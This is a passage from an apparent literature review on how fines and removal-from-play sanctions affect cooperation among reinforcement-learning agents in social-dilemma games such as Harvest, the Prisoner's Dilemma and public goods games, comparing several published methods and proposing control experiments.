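Giving agents more information sometimes reduced cooperation. When the network that decides on fines could also see reputations, cooperation collapsed into defection or fell to a low level under both kinds of punishment. Whether a fine is profitable depends only on the target's last move, so seeing reputations may have made it harder to learn which targets were profitable to fine.

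Results were broadly similar for populations of 5 to 30 agents. Dasgupta and Musolesi also cite *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, by Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, as showing that third-party punishment can promote cooperation among as many as 128 Q-learning agents.

### Fines at a fixed rate

Researchers can isolate the effect of fines on their targets by using agents that do not have to learn to fine. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, placed 10,000 Q-learning agents on a square grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. If only one player defects, it earns 1.1 and the cooperator earns −0.1.

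In each round, every cooperator has a 20 per cent chance of fining all the defectors next to it. This chance is fixed, so the agents learn whether to cooperate but not whether to punish. An agent cannot cooperate and leave the fining to others, so if fining is expensive, it can avoid the expense only by defecting.

Defecting gains an agent 0.1 points per neighbour, or 0.4 in total, before any fines. The next table shows how this gain changes on average if a fine takes 1 point from the agent punished and 0.4 from the punisher.

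| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fines if the agent defects | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of fining if it cooperates | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Immediate advantage of cooperating | −0.72 | −0.44 | −0.16 | +0.12 | +0.40 |

An agent surrounded by cooperators does better to cooperate, because it faces many possible punishers and has nobody to fine. If it is surrounded by defectors instead, it does better to defect, since it faces no punishers and has many agents to fine. The table does not include future rewards, which the agents also take into account.

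Without fines, about 47 per cent of the agents cooperated. As the fine got larger, cooperation rose gradually if fining cost little, but abruptly if it cost a lot. For example, when each fine cost 0.4 to impose, almost no agents cooperated in the long run if the fine was 0.62, but most did if it was 0.63.

In both of those runs, cooperation started near one-half and then fell. The outcome depended on whether small clusters of cooperators survived the fall. Zhao and colleagues examined the Q-tables from a run with similar behaviour and found that agents had learned to prefer cooperating when at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood, including themselves, had just cooperated. A defector next to the straight edge of a cluster has only one cooperating neighbour, so it keeps defecting. If another agent beside it happens to cooperate, the defector has two cooperating neighbours and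 switches. Cooperation then spreads along the edge of the cluster, one agent after another.

Near the threshold, the same settings could produce either outcome, depending on how the agents started. History also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues raised the cost of fining from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again, the level of cooperation over part of that range depended on whether the cost was rising or falling. If fining became so costly that cooperation collapsed, a designer might therefore have to cut the cost well below the point of collapse to restore cooperation.

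Fines that were weak but expensive to impose were worse than no fines. With the cost at 0.4 and the fine below the threshold, cooperation fell from 47 per cent to almost zero, because the fines deterred few defectors and the cost of imposing them led cooperators to defect. Agents that could choose whether to fine would presumably stop fining rather than defect. Cooperation might then return to about 47 per cent, but the group would lose any further cooperation that a strong fine could have added.

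### When selfish learners take up a fine

Direct punishment with the payment of 7 seems to give a selfish agent a good opportunity to learn to fine. The punisher loses 3 points for fining a defector, and the two players stay together for ten rounds. A cooperator earns nothing from a defecting partner and 3 points a round from a cooperating one. If a fine in the first round made a defecting partner cooperate from the next round on, the punisher would gain 27 points over the remaining nine rounds.

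No agent learned to do this, and the design helps explain why. Under direct punishment, the network that decides whether to cooperate receives only the two players' previous moves as input, so an agent cannot respond to a fine in the next round. It can adjust to fines only through learning, which took hundreds of episodes. People in Fehr and Gaechter's experiments could respond in the next round. An agent that could observe and respond to fines might make fining worthwhile for a selfish partner, but these experiments did not include one.

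The second-order free-rider problem is a further obstacle in larger groups. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) studied learners that adjust their policies directly in a public goods game where punishers pay to fine defectors. Contributors who never fined always earned more than punishers, so a learner has a reason to stop fining even if it keeps contributing.

Price competition may be an exception, because a price cut can both hurt a rival and win customers. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), Q-learning sellers learned to keep prices high. When one cut its price, the other responded a period later with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller ended up worse off. The sellers learned to do this without any added reward for punishing, but Q-learners in a trading game did not.

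It is also unclear whether those sellers had learned to punish. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) paired 2,048 trained pricing agents with an opponent that kept its price high until the other seller undercut it, and then kept its price low for good. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents undercut this opponent, and they never went back to cooperating. The paper argues that agents with a real rule of retaliation would have behaved differently towards an opponent that punishes than towards one that never reacts. It also cites Epivent and Lambin's finding that the same kind of agent "punishes" rivals for raising their prices towards the competitive level when the available prices are shifted downwards. The agents may have learned a pattern of price changes that happens to hurt a rival that departs from it, without learning to respond to threats.

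Agents also differ in when they stop fining. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents largely stopped once few defectors were left, because the game rewarded them only for punishing defectors. An envious agent has a reason to continue as long as anyone is ahead of it, even if the group is harvesting sustainably. A selfish agent that loses reward by fining and gets nothing back stops while defectors are still common.

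## One harvesting game under both sanctions

Perolat and colleagues' commons game and Hughes and colleagues' Harvest are similar. In both, apples grow back only near other apples, and agents that eat too fast strip the map. Selfish agents recovered from overharvesting in the first game, which has a time-out beam, but failed in the second, which has a fining beam. The games differ in much more than the beam, so these results don't show that removal works and fines don't.

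| | Perolat and colleagues, 2017 | Hughes and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 12 | 5 |
| Learning algorithm | Deep Q-network | A3C, an actor-critic method |
| What an agent sees | 20 squares ahead, 10 to each side | A window of 15 by 15 squares |
| Regrowth per step, no apples nearby | 0 | 0 |
| Regrowth, 1 apple nearby | 1% | 0.5% |
| Regrowth, 2 nearby | 1% | 2% |
| Regrowth, 3 or 4 nearby | 5% | 5% |
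| Regrowth, 5 or more nearby | 10% | 5% |
| Effect of a hit on the target | Out of play for 25 steps | Loses 50 points |
| Effect of a hit on the user | No change in points | Loses 1 point |
| Selfish agents | Overharvested, then recovered to slightly above their early level | Failed to harvest sustainably |

Any of these differences could affect the outcome. One absent agent is a fifth of a five-player group but only a twelfth of a twelve-player group. In the newer game, a bare spot with two apples nearby recovers twice as fast as in the older game, while one with five or more recovers half as fast, so the same harvesting habits could deplete one map but not the other.

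The algorithms also explore differently. The Q-learners fire occasional random shots throughout training, so they can discover when firing starts to increase their reward. A3C agents have no fixed minimum rate of random actions, so if they almost stop firing early in training, they have few chances to discover such a change.

To isolate the effect of the sanction, researchers would have to give the twelve Q-learners a fining beam, or the five A3C agents a time-out beam, and change nothing else. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

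Other results suggest that the time-out beam was not enough to produce the recovery. Selfish agents in Melting Pot and SocialJax also had removal beams, and they overharvested on open maps. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) came closer to the 2017 set-up, with ten deep Q-networks and a time-out beam. The selfish agents' average harvest peaked at about 67 apples each early in training, then fell to about 50. The average step at which they collected apples fell from about 480 to 260. The harvest never recovered, although training continued past episode 5,000 and the recovery in the commons game began at around episode 1,500.

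Fining games also differ in when the agent firing the beam loses points. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses Harvest with the same 50-point fine but describes a 1-point deduction for every shot, whereas Hughes and colleagues deduct points from the shooter only for a hit. An agent that fires a dozen shots in an episode and misses with all of them loses 12 points under the first rule and none under the second.

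### What a hit is worth in apples

Suppose, for illustration, that each agent eats 0.2 apples a step and needs three steps to aim. A target removed for 25 steps then loses 5 apples. The fine takes 50 points, ten times as much.

This affects how often others have to hit an agent before it changes its behaviour. If the last apple in a patch is worth 1 point, eating it stops being worthwhile when doing so raises the chance of a fine by more than 2 percentage points. With a time-out, the chance has to rise by more than 20 percentage points.

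The gap widens as apples run out. On a nearly bare map where the target eats only 0.02 apples a step, a time-out makes it miss half an apple. That wouldn't deter it from eating an apple now, even if a time-out were certain to follow. Removal is therefore a weak deterrent when apples are scarce, while the fine takes 50 points however many apples are left.

An agent that fires loses 0.6 apples by spending three steps aiming. In a two-player game, it can eat all 5 apples that the target would have eaten, for a net gain of 4.4. With more players, it has to share them, and the next table assumes that the remaining players share them equally.

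| Players | Extra apples for each survivor | Remover's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.45 | −0.15 |

With twelve players, the remover gets back 0.45 apples, which is less than it lost by aiming. The other ten survivors each get the same amount without aiming, which is again the second-order free-rider problem.

With five players, an agent gains by removing another even if the remaining players share the harvest equally. The selfish agents in Harvest might therefore have used a time-out beam if given one, and more readily than agents in a group of twelve would. Changing the number of agents can reverse the incentive to fire under the same sanction.

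Aiming speed also affects whether an agent gains from firing. An agent in the twelve-player game that could aim in two steps would lose only 0.4 apples while aiming and gain slightly more than that from the removal. As long as the remover and the target eat at the same rate, the overall harvest rate doesn't affect whether firing produces a net gain, because the loss from aiming and the gain from removal grow together.

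An agent that fines another loses 1.6 points in this example, 0.6 for aiming and 1 for the hit. It recovers none of this unless the target eats less afterwards. In a five-player game where the other four agents share whatever the target leaves, the target would have to leave 6.4 apples for the agent to break even. At 0.2 apples a step, the target would have to eat nothing for 32 steps, which is longer than a time-out lasts. A learner that changes its habits gradually over many episodes is unlikely to respond so strongly to one fine.

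These sums leave out regrowth. Apples that the target doesn't eat help more apples grow, so a removal can gain the survivors more than 5 apples. A fine that leads to lasting restraint can also gain the group far more than the fining agent gives up, but most of that benefit goes to other agents.

### Why agents in a group of twelve still fire

Agents in the twelve-player game learned to fire often, although by this arithmetic they should leave one another alone. The most likely reason is that survivors don't share the removed agent's apples equally. Agents compete for the apples near them, so an agent on the far side of the map from a removal gets nothing from it. A remover breaks even if it gets 12 per cent of the apples its target leaves, and an equal split would give it only 9 per cent. If only two agents are at a patch, the remover may get nearly all of the apples its target leaves, as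 in a two-player game.

An agent also loses less by aiming when apples are scarce. If it would otherwise collect 0.02 apples a step, aiming for three steps loses it only 0.06 apples. The gain can be much larger if its rival is standing beside the last good patch. This fits the order in which the agents learned to fire, first when apples were very scarce and only later when they were more plentiful.

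An agent that holds a territory has more to gain from removing an intruder. Removal protects the apples the intruder would have eaten in the next 25 steps, as well as those that seed later growth. The owner can then eat the new apples itself.

The beam is five squares wide and removes any agent in its path, so a single shot may remove two rivals. Agents can also fire in self-defence, because a removed rival can't fire for 25 steps. An agent that hits a rival who was about to hit it saves its own 5 apples. This gives agents a reason to fire even when the target has taken very little.

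### Does removal deter, or only incapacitate?

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to incapacitation, but some deterrence may also have contributed. Agents that lost 25 steps whenever they approached a contested patch might have learned to stay away from it.

The fine in Harvest could only deter. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the fines that envious agents imposed there as enough to teach restraint. It is less clear whether the fined agents learned to leave the last apples in a patch or only to keep away from the agent that fined them. Hughes and colleagues measured total reward, apples eaten and average time of collection, which would all improve in either case.

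Removal probably teaches restraint less well than those fines did. Envious agents mostly fined overharvesters, but a selfish remover fires at whoever is in its way, so a neighbour that leaves the last apples may be hit as often as one that eats them. The neighbour can learn to dodge or avoid other agents, but it has little reason to eat more slowly.

Counting sanctions is not enough to show whether punishment promotes cooperation. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) uses a game in which eating a taboo berry marks an agent until another agent punishes it. Agents spent less time marked as training went on, which could mean that they broke the rule less often or that others punished them sooner. The paper therefore also counts the taboo berries that agents ate. The equivalent in a harvesting game is to count how often agents eat the last apples in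 a patch.

Four controls would help to separate the two effects:

| Control | If removal only incapacitates | If removal also deters |
|---|---|---|
| Remove agents at random, as often as the beam does | Apples last as long as with the beam | Apples run out sooner |
| Train a smaller group without the beam | Apples last about as long | Apples run out sooner |
| Switch off the beam after training and stop further learning | Agents soon strip the map | Agents still leave some of the last apples |
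| Count each agent's harvesting in depleted areas before and after it is hit | No change | Harvesting falls |

The peace measure determines how often to remove agents at random in the first control and how many agents to include in the second. If an average of nine of the twelve agents remain in play with the beam, the random removals should also leave nine in play on average, and the smaller group should have nine members.

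Agents tend to fire the beam where apples are scarce, and random removals would not reproduce that pattern. If apples ran out sooner under random removal, the beam's better targeting could explain the difference as well as deterrence could. To check, researchers could take a group that had trained without a beam and was no longer learning, and remove agents from depleted patches. These agents could not learn to avoid removal, so any improvement would have to come from incapacitation.

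Switching off the beam could hide restraint some agents had learned. An agent that harvests carefully inside its own territory can't keep intruders out without the beam, so its apples would disappear even if it kept harvesting carefully. The agents might also keep firing the disabled beam, wasting time they would otherwise have spent eating. Researchers would need to record who ate the last apples as well as how long the apples lasted.

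The before-and-after count has a different problem, since it may miss gradual changes in behavior. The networks in the commons game choose each action from what the agent currently sees, with no memory of earlier hits, so an agent may behave the same way just before and just after a time-out even if many time-outs have changed its habits. A better comparison would follow agents over hundreds of episodes and test whether those that others hit most often at depleted patches later ate less there.

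### The nearest experiments

A literature search up to October 2026 found no study that ran any of these four controls or that trained the same artificial learners in one environment with removal and then with fines.

Some existing work comes close to comparing fines with removal from play among learning agents in a single game. Liu and colleagues compared exclusion with fines in one public goods game, but their players copied ready-made strategies. Dasgupta and Musolesi used learning agents but compared fines from partners with fines from outsiders. In Melting Pot's Allelopathic Harvest, a second hit both removes the target and takes 10 points from it, so researchers cannot tell the effects of the two sanctions apart.

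Perolat and colleagues' group without the beam harvested less sustainably, but taking away the beam throughout training removes incapacitation and any deterrence together.

The same control gave the opposite result in an earlier version of Allelopathic Harvest. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) gave 24 agents a beam that temporarily removed others from play. The agents could replant berries in any of five colours, and berries ripened faster the more of them shared a colour. Each agent earned 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. All the agents therefore gained if the group settled on one colour, but their favourite colours differed.

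The group settled on a colour more thoroughly with the beam disabled. Agents fired more when they were split into groups with different favourite colours than when they all shared one. When every berry started the same colour, they didn't fire at all, even if their favourites differed. Agents seem to have used the beam as a weapon in the conflict over colours. Removing an agent also stops it from planting, so incapacitation can hold back a group that needs its members to work.

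*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has two tests that, compared with each other, nearly isolate the effect of the beam. In both, five trained agents share the open Commons Harvest map with two outsiders that overharvest, but the outsiders zap in only one. The comparison shows how much the trained agents lose or gain when the outsiders can remove them. It can't show whether removal teaches restraint, because the trained agents don't learn during the tests and the outsiders aren't trying to punish overharvesting.

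Wu and Silva also report a case where harvesting improved while agents removed one another less. In three of the game's four versions, agents judged those they could see. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view, and rose if they saw it stand beside such an apple without eating it. It also fell if the agent fired at another whose reputation wasn't negative. Firing at an agent with a negative reputation didn't affect the shooter's own. Agents kept their judgments to themselves in one version, shared them with nearby agents in another, and shared them with everyone in the third.

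In all three versions, agents collected more than 110 apples each, over twice as many as the selfish agents ended up with. Apples lasted longer even though more agents were in play, so incapacitation can't explain the improvement.

It may not have come from the threat of removal either. At every step, an agent's reward included its reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1. A rise in reputation from 0 to 0.2 added 0.2 points a step, as much as the agents in the worked example earn from apples. When an agent was seen overharvesting, its reputation fell, which worked like an automatic fine and took no reward from the observers.

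Agents aimed more accurately with reputations than without, and most accurately when everyone shared opinions. But the rules penalized firing at agents in good standing, so agents had a reason to aim well even if their shots deterred nobody. Rewards were also less equal when everyone shared opinions. Wu and Silva suggest that the whole group could then identify an agent with a bad reputation and remove it repeatedly, leaving it little chance to recover by showing restraint. All four versions had the time-out beam, so they don't show whether reputation would have worked as well without it.

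## Learning methods that push agents to punish

Ordinary learners tend to stop fining because they lose points immediately and benefit later, if at all. An agent's estimate of future reward stops at the end of the current episode, so it may leave out the benefit. If a fine makes a neighbour more restrained fifty episodes later, the punisher earns more, but its learning procedure doesn't connect that reward with the fine.

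When Tang and colleagues gave standard independent learners a punishing action, the learners often failed to cooperate. Researchers have mostly responded by rewarding agents for punishing. A few have instead taken the decision to punish away from the agents.

### Letting the punisher keep the fine

In Schmid and colleagues' penalty game, the punisher receives whatever the target loses. At each step, the game pairs agents at random, and each agent chooses whether to cooperate and names an action to penalise. If its partner takes that action, the agent receives the penalty from the partner. Agents lose nothing for guessing wrong.

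Schmid and colleagues used independent Q-learners. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting gains a player 0.5 points, a penalty of 2 points worked best, and both players learned to cooperate within about 500 steps. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, more than 90 per cent of agents cooperated when penalties were available. Without penalties, cooperation was low and unstable.

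The agents learn both whether to cooperate and what to penalise, while the designer fixes the size of the penalty and who receives it. Penalties transfer reward from the targets to the punishers, so the group's total reward doesn't change.

An agent loses nothing for a wrong guess, so it earns most by naming the action its partners take most often. Once nearly everyone cooperates, that means penalising cooperation. In the 64-agent game with a penalty of 160 points, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection, about 10 cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation. With about 60 agents cooperating, an agent that penalised cooperation would collect roughly 150 points a step on average, compared with about 10 for one that penalised defection.

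Most agents could have earned far more by penalising cooperators. Schmid and colleagues analysed the two-player game and found no stable equilibrium. They suggest that the agents settle on cooperation because they gradually stop exploring. If agents kept exploring, more of them might start to penalise cooperation. If enough did, cooperating would no longer protect anyone from penalties.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) examines how agents learn to enforce a taboo. The 2020 preprint, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, describes the game in detail. Agents eat berries of 24 colours, and each berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, each berry that agent eats is worth only 1 point. The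 delay makes it hard to learn which colour caused the loss.

When the poisonous berry is taboo, eating it marks the agent in a way that only other agents can see. A punisher loses 20 points for each hit but receives 35 if the target is marked:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Change in group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | 35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | 35 | −55 |

Ignoring the time spent aiming, an agent gains from punishing if more than about 57 per cent of its hits land on marked targets. The first hit also removes the mark, so agents have a reason to compete for targets instead of leaving punishment to others.

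In the preprint, some agents also trained with a second taboo, against eating a harmless berry. If all colours are equally common and agents eat at random, the second taboo doubles the rate at which they break a rule, so they get more practice at recognising marks and aiming. With both taboos, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of training. In the published version, Köster and colleagues report that the taboo on the harmless berry further improved overall returns. The group still loses 20 points, the value of five berries, each time an agent is correctly punished for eating the harmless berry, so the extra practice must have been valuable.

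The agents have to learn to avoid taboo berries and to find and punish marked agents. The taboos, the marks and the reward for punishing are built into the game, and the reward comes out of the points the target loses.

This is good evidence that agents can learn to enforce a rule when rewarded for it, but weak evidence about cooperation, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it and berries grow back so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. An agent that obeys the important taboo is therefore protecting itself. In a cooperation problem, an agent can gain at the others' expense, for example by taking the last apples from a shared orchard.

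### Rewarding agents for punishing what others punish

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents learn what to punish from a public record. The record covers every occasion when one agent could have punished another by zapping it, including what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would zap in a given situation. During training, the agent receives a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts a zap and a penalty for zapping when the classifier does not. The penalty was twice the bonus in the main experiments. They call this design the Classifier Norm Model.

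Agents usually don't zap when they have the chance, but the classifier's training gives zaps and missed chances equal total weight. The classifier therefore predicts a zap wherever zaps are more common than usual, even if they are still rare there. If agents zap free riders slightly more often early in training, the classifier can pick this up, and the bonus then strengthens the tendency. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "bandwagon" effect.

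The model was tested in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents do best if they all plant the same colour of berry. In a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, apples grow only if agents clean more of one kind than the other. Both games colour each agent according to the work it last did and turn it grey when it has recently eaten without working, so free riders are easy to recognise.

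In both games, groups with the classifier earned more than groups of ordinary actor-critic learners, even after subtracting the points agents lost to punishment and excluding the training bonus. Agents with the classifier zapped about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from a change in when and whom they zapped.

The classifier can also strengthen a bad habit. Half the agents in the berry game preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free riders, the classifier learns to label planting blue as acceptable.

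Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they kept training it in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that agents still zapped cooperators by accident, which trained the classifier to mark cooperators for punishment. Another is that once agents stopped doing something the group disapproved of, the classifier got no new examples of it and stopped classifying it as disapproved.

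Agents that learned only from the sanctions they had witnessed did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents that learned from the full public record. When Vinitsky and colleagues made the bonus and the penalty equal, each worth slightly less than an apple, the group's reward fell a little but stayed above that of ordinary learners.

The agents learn which behaviour their group punishes, but their motive to join in is a bonus that the designer adds only to the signal they learn from. Punishers spend time aiming but lose no points for firing.

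### Choosing sanctions for the whole group

In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), agents learn which role to take but never decide whether to punish. They try different roles and favour the one that has brought the best rewards. Some roles the group needs bring poor rewards, so self-interested learners leave them unfilled.

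A table of rules sets how much an agent in each role must reward or punish an agent in any other role. The rewards and fines start at random values, and a search procedure repeatedly alters, adds or deletes rules. After each change, the agents learn their roles under the new table. The procedure keeps the change if it raises the group's average payoff, minus a small deduction for every rule. The resulting rules redistribute reward to agents in useful roles that would otherwise bring too little reward. Groups with these rules earned more than groups of self-interested or altruistic learners.

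The agents fund the rewards, and those with no recent income pay nothing. The second-order free-rider problem doesn't arise, because no agent can refuse to follow the table. Yaman and colleagues justify this compulsion by assuming a "metanorm", a rule that everyone must enforce the group's other rules. They acknowledge that compulsory sanctions could teach agents to do anything. The model shows that a search for high group payoffs can find useful sanctions, but it gives no reason to expect self-interested agents to carry them out.

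In *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) make punishment voluntary but change its payoff. They use an evolutionary model without reinforcement learning. One population plays a public goods game, and each player has an overseer from a second population who decides before the game whether to punish defection. If the player defects and the overseer has chosen to punish, the overseer loses α and the player loses β.

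Overseers also receive an "environmental" payoff that depends on their choice and on whether the player cooperates. If ρ is the share of players who cooperate, punishing overseers become more common when

δ_C ρ + (δ_D − α)(1 − ρ) > 0

Here δ_C is how much more reward an overseer gets from the environment for choosing to punish when the player cooperates, and δ_D is the same difference when the player defects. If both are zero, the share of overseers who punish falls as long as anyone defects. If δ_C is positive and δ_D is greater than α, that share always rises, and the population ends with every overseer punishing and every player cooperating.

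Wang and colleagues point out that the environmental payoffs can be negative in this case, so punishment need not be rewarding. But an overseer who punishes a defector still does better than one who doesn't. The model therefore removes the disadvantage that makes costly punishment hard to explain, and neither population has to supply the extra payoff.

If punishing has an advantage against defectors but a disadvantage when players cooperate, punishment spreads while defection is common and declines once players cooperate, which allows defectors to return. This is like the small cycles in some of Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations, where punishers profited only from fining defectors.

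### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang and colleagues wanted agents to use fines without a reward for punishing. In their 2026 method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, a network learns which actions are harmful, and a fixed rule determines when and how heavily to fine them.

Each agent trains a separate "defection predictor" network. The network uses what the agent sees and what everyone except the target is doing to assign a probability to each action the target could take. Training raises the probability of actions that leave the agent with less reward, while a second term in the training objective keeps the network from putting all the probability on one action. The rule counts an action as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, so the threshold is 20 per cent when there are five possible actions.

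"Defection" here means harm to the agent judging it. In the five-player public goods game, a player that keeps its token reduces each of the others' scores by 0.6 points, so an action that harms one agent also harms the group. In a shared orchard, an action may harm one agent without harming the group, because a neighbour that carefully eats one apple from a dense patch still leaves less for the agent watching it. The training objective, as Tang and colleagues write it, also uses only the agent's reward at the same step, so it could miss the later harm from eating the last apple in a patch.

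After training the predictor, the researchers freeze it and train the policy that chooses the agent's ordinary actions. The rule fines the most harmful action in full and other harmful actions in proportion to their probabilities. In a version of the public goods game with partial contributions, the fine was 100 per cent of its maximum for giving nothing, 79 per cent for giving a tenth of a token, 70 per cent for giving a fifth and zero for giving the whole token.

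The rule also adjusts how often the agent fines each target. It divides time into windows and generally counts a window as ineffective if the target defected often and no less than before. The chance of a fine for each defection is then

p = 1 − (ineffective windows ÷ completed windows)

with the very first window left out of both counts. The second always counts as effective. An agent that never stops defecting therefore faces a certain fine in the first three windows, but a 50 per cent chance in the fourth and 10 per cent by the twelfth. This limits what the punisher spends on a target that isn't responding. It also means that a target can reduce its own fines by continuing to defect, which a more far-sighted opponent might exploit.

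A full-strength fine subtracts δ from the target's reward and c from the punisher's, and the agents learn from these reduced rewards. But the policy does not control the fines, so even if fining loses an agent more reward than it gains, the agent can learn to stop only indirectly, by changing its ordinary actions.

### The proof and the price of fining

Tang and colleagues offer a proof that their agents converge on cooperation in the five-player public goods game. Fines deter free riding if they total more than 0.4, so a δ of just over 0.1 should be enough when all four other players impose it. The cost of fining others doesn't affect a player's choice between contributing and free riding, because the rule makes the player pay it either way. The proof thus assumes that everyone punishes, which the second-order free-rider problem puts in doubt.

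In the experiments, agents cooperated fully with a fine of 0.3 or more at every cost tested, up to 1.4. With a fine of 0.2, they did so only if it cost no more than 0.4. The theory predicts success at 0.2 whatever the cost, but Tang and colleagues call the results highly consistent with it. They suggest that high costs make it harder to learn to cooperate when the fine is small.

In some of the successful cases, agents give up 1.4 points to take 0.3 from a target. An agent free to choose whether to punish would have little reason to do this unless the fine greatly changed behaviour. These results show that agents can learn to cooperate from fines when punishment is automatic, but not that they would learn to punish.

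### Four games and seven baselines

The main tests use four games on small grids. The fine costs the punisher as much as it takes from the target.

| Game | Agents | Dilemma | Full fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the partner's colour costs the partner 2 | 1.1 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing a snow pile gives every agent 6 points and costs the one that clears it 4 | 2.1 |
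| Stag Hunt | 4 | A stag gives 10 shared points but takes at least two hunters; one agent can catch a hare for 1 point | 0.4 |
| Foraging | 12 | Common berries earn 3 points; some agents can take forbidden berries for 4, which cuts the value of common berries to 1 for good | 0.7 |

The researchers chose each fine to offset the gain from defecting. In the Coin Game, one fine of 1.1 outweighs the 1 point from a stolen coin. In the Stag Hunt, three fines of 0.4 outweigh the reward for a hare. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how much agents gain by defecting, even though the agents learn to recognise defection themselves.

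Tang and colleagues compared their method with seven others. Four were general learning methods with an added punishing action: independent actor-critic learners; LOLA, which accounts for how other agents learn; a method that rewards agents for influencing others; and D3C, in which agents mix their rewards. The other three were Schmid and colleagues' transfers, the Classifier Norm Model, and "RL Punish", which trains one network to act and another to punish.

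Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation did best overall. D3C did well in the Coin Game and Snowdrift but learned more slowly. In Foraging, it did worse than the independent learners. Agents trained with LOLA or the influence method learned to leave some of their partner's coins alone. None of the baselines stopped agents from taking forbidden berries in Foraging.

The comparison gives the new method an advantage because its agents fine any visible target automatically, while agents with an added punishing action have to discover when to use it. A better test of whether agents learn to punish would keep the trained predictor but let each agent's policy decide whether to fine.

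RL Punish did surprisingly badly. According to Tang and colleagues, both of its networks learned to maximise the group's total reward from the game. Taking a partner's coin lowers that total by 1 point, so the agents should have left those coins alone even without punishment. Yet they kept collecting coins of both colours. Either they had trouble learning a simple game or the baseline differed from its description.

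The results for the Classifier Norm Model are also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues report that in the Coin Game both agents ended up punishing every action to collect the training bonus, and neither learned to collect coins. A classifier trained on the agents' own sanctions could produce this outcome, because if the agents punish everything, it learns to label every action as punishable. But Tang and colleagues cite Yaman and colleagues' paper on division of labour for the model, and that paper has no classifier and no such bonus, so it is unclear how closely they followed the original design, including its frozen classifier.

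### What the reported rewards leave out

Tang and colleagues report "collective environment reward", which is what the agents earn from the game before fines and the cost of imposing them. The ablation study, which removes one part of the method at a time, uses the same measure:

| Game | Full method | Chance of punishing fixed at 1 | Untrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 24.62 | 0.01 |
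| Snowdrift | 119.62 | 119.46 | 31.80 |
| Stag Hunt | 18.96 | 18.96 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.28 | 438.76 | 60.65 |

The predictor is essential. When an untrained network replaced it, agents fined one another for arbitrary actions and lost most of their reward from the game.

Fixing the probability of punishment at 1 lowered reward by less than 0.2 per cent in every game. Tang and colleagues explain that agents trained together learned to avoid fines, so little defection was left to punish. The adjustable probability therefore did almost nothing to promote cooperation in these tests. Its other purpose is to avoid the cost of useless fines, but the table omits that cost and so cannot show any saving.

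Separate tests in the public goods game and the Stag Hunt do support this second purpose. The agent punished a constant defector less often over time, while a version with a fixed probability kept punishing it heavily. Opponents that could learn, including ordinary ones without the punishment rule, moved towards cooperation, and the agent then fined them less. These tests also give some evidence that the fines change how independent learners behave.

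The omitted losses could still matter. Each full fine in the Coin Game lowers the two agents' combined reward by 2.2 points, so twelve in an episode would cancel the reported 24.6. If agents rarely fine each other by the end of training, their rewards after fines would be close to those in the table. Tang and colleagues say that punishment became infrequent but don't give the rewards after fines.

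A further reason to check is that the rule scales fines by comparing an action's probability with that of the most harmful action in the same situation, however mild that harm is. Suppose the target is too far away to affect the agent, and the predictor gives the target's five possible actions probabilities of 20.2, 20.1, 20, 19.9 and 19.8 per cent. The rule would fine the first action at full strength and the second almost as heavily, although the differences are probably noise. The agents spared constant cooperators in the two games tested. But in larger worlds, where many actions affect nobody else, mistaken fines could be more common, and environment reward would not include the points lost to them.

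### Should punishers be paid?

The next table compares what happens to each side's points when an agent punishes a target that its method treats as an offender.

| Method | Punisher | Target | Can the agent decline to punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, two players | +2 | −2 | Yes |
| Berry taboos | +15 | −35 | Yes |
| Classifier Norm Model, second hit | 0, plus a training bonus | −10 and 25 steps out of play | Yes |
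| Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, Coin Game | −1.1 | −1.1 | No |

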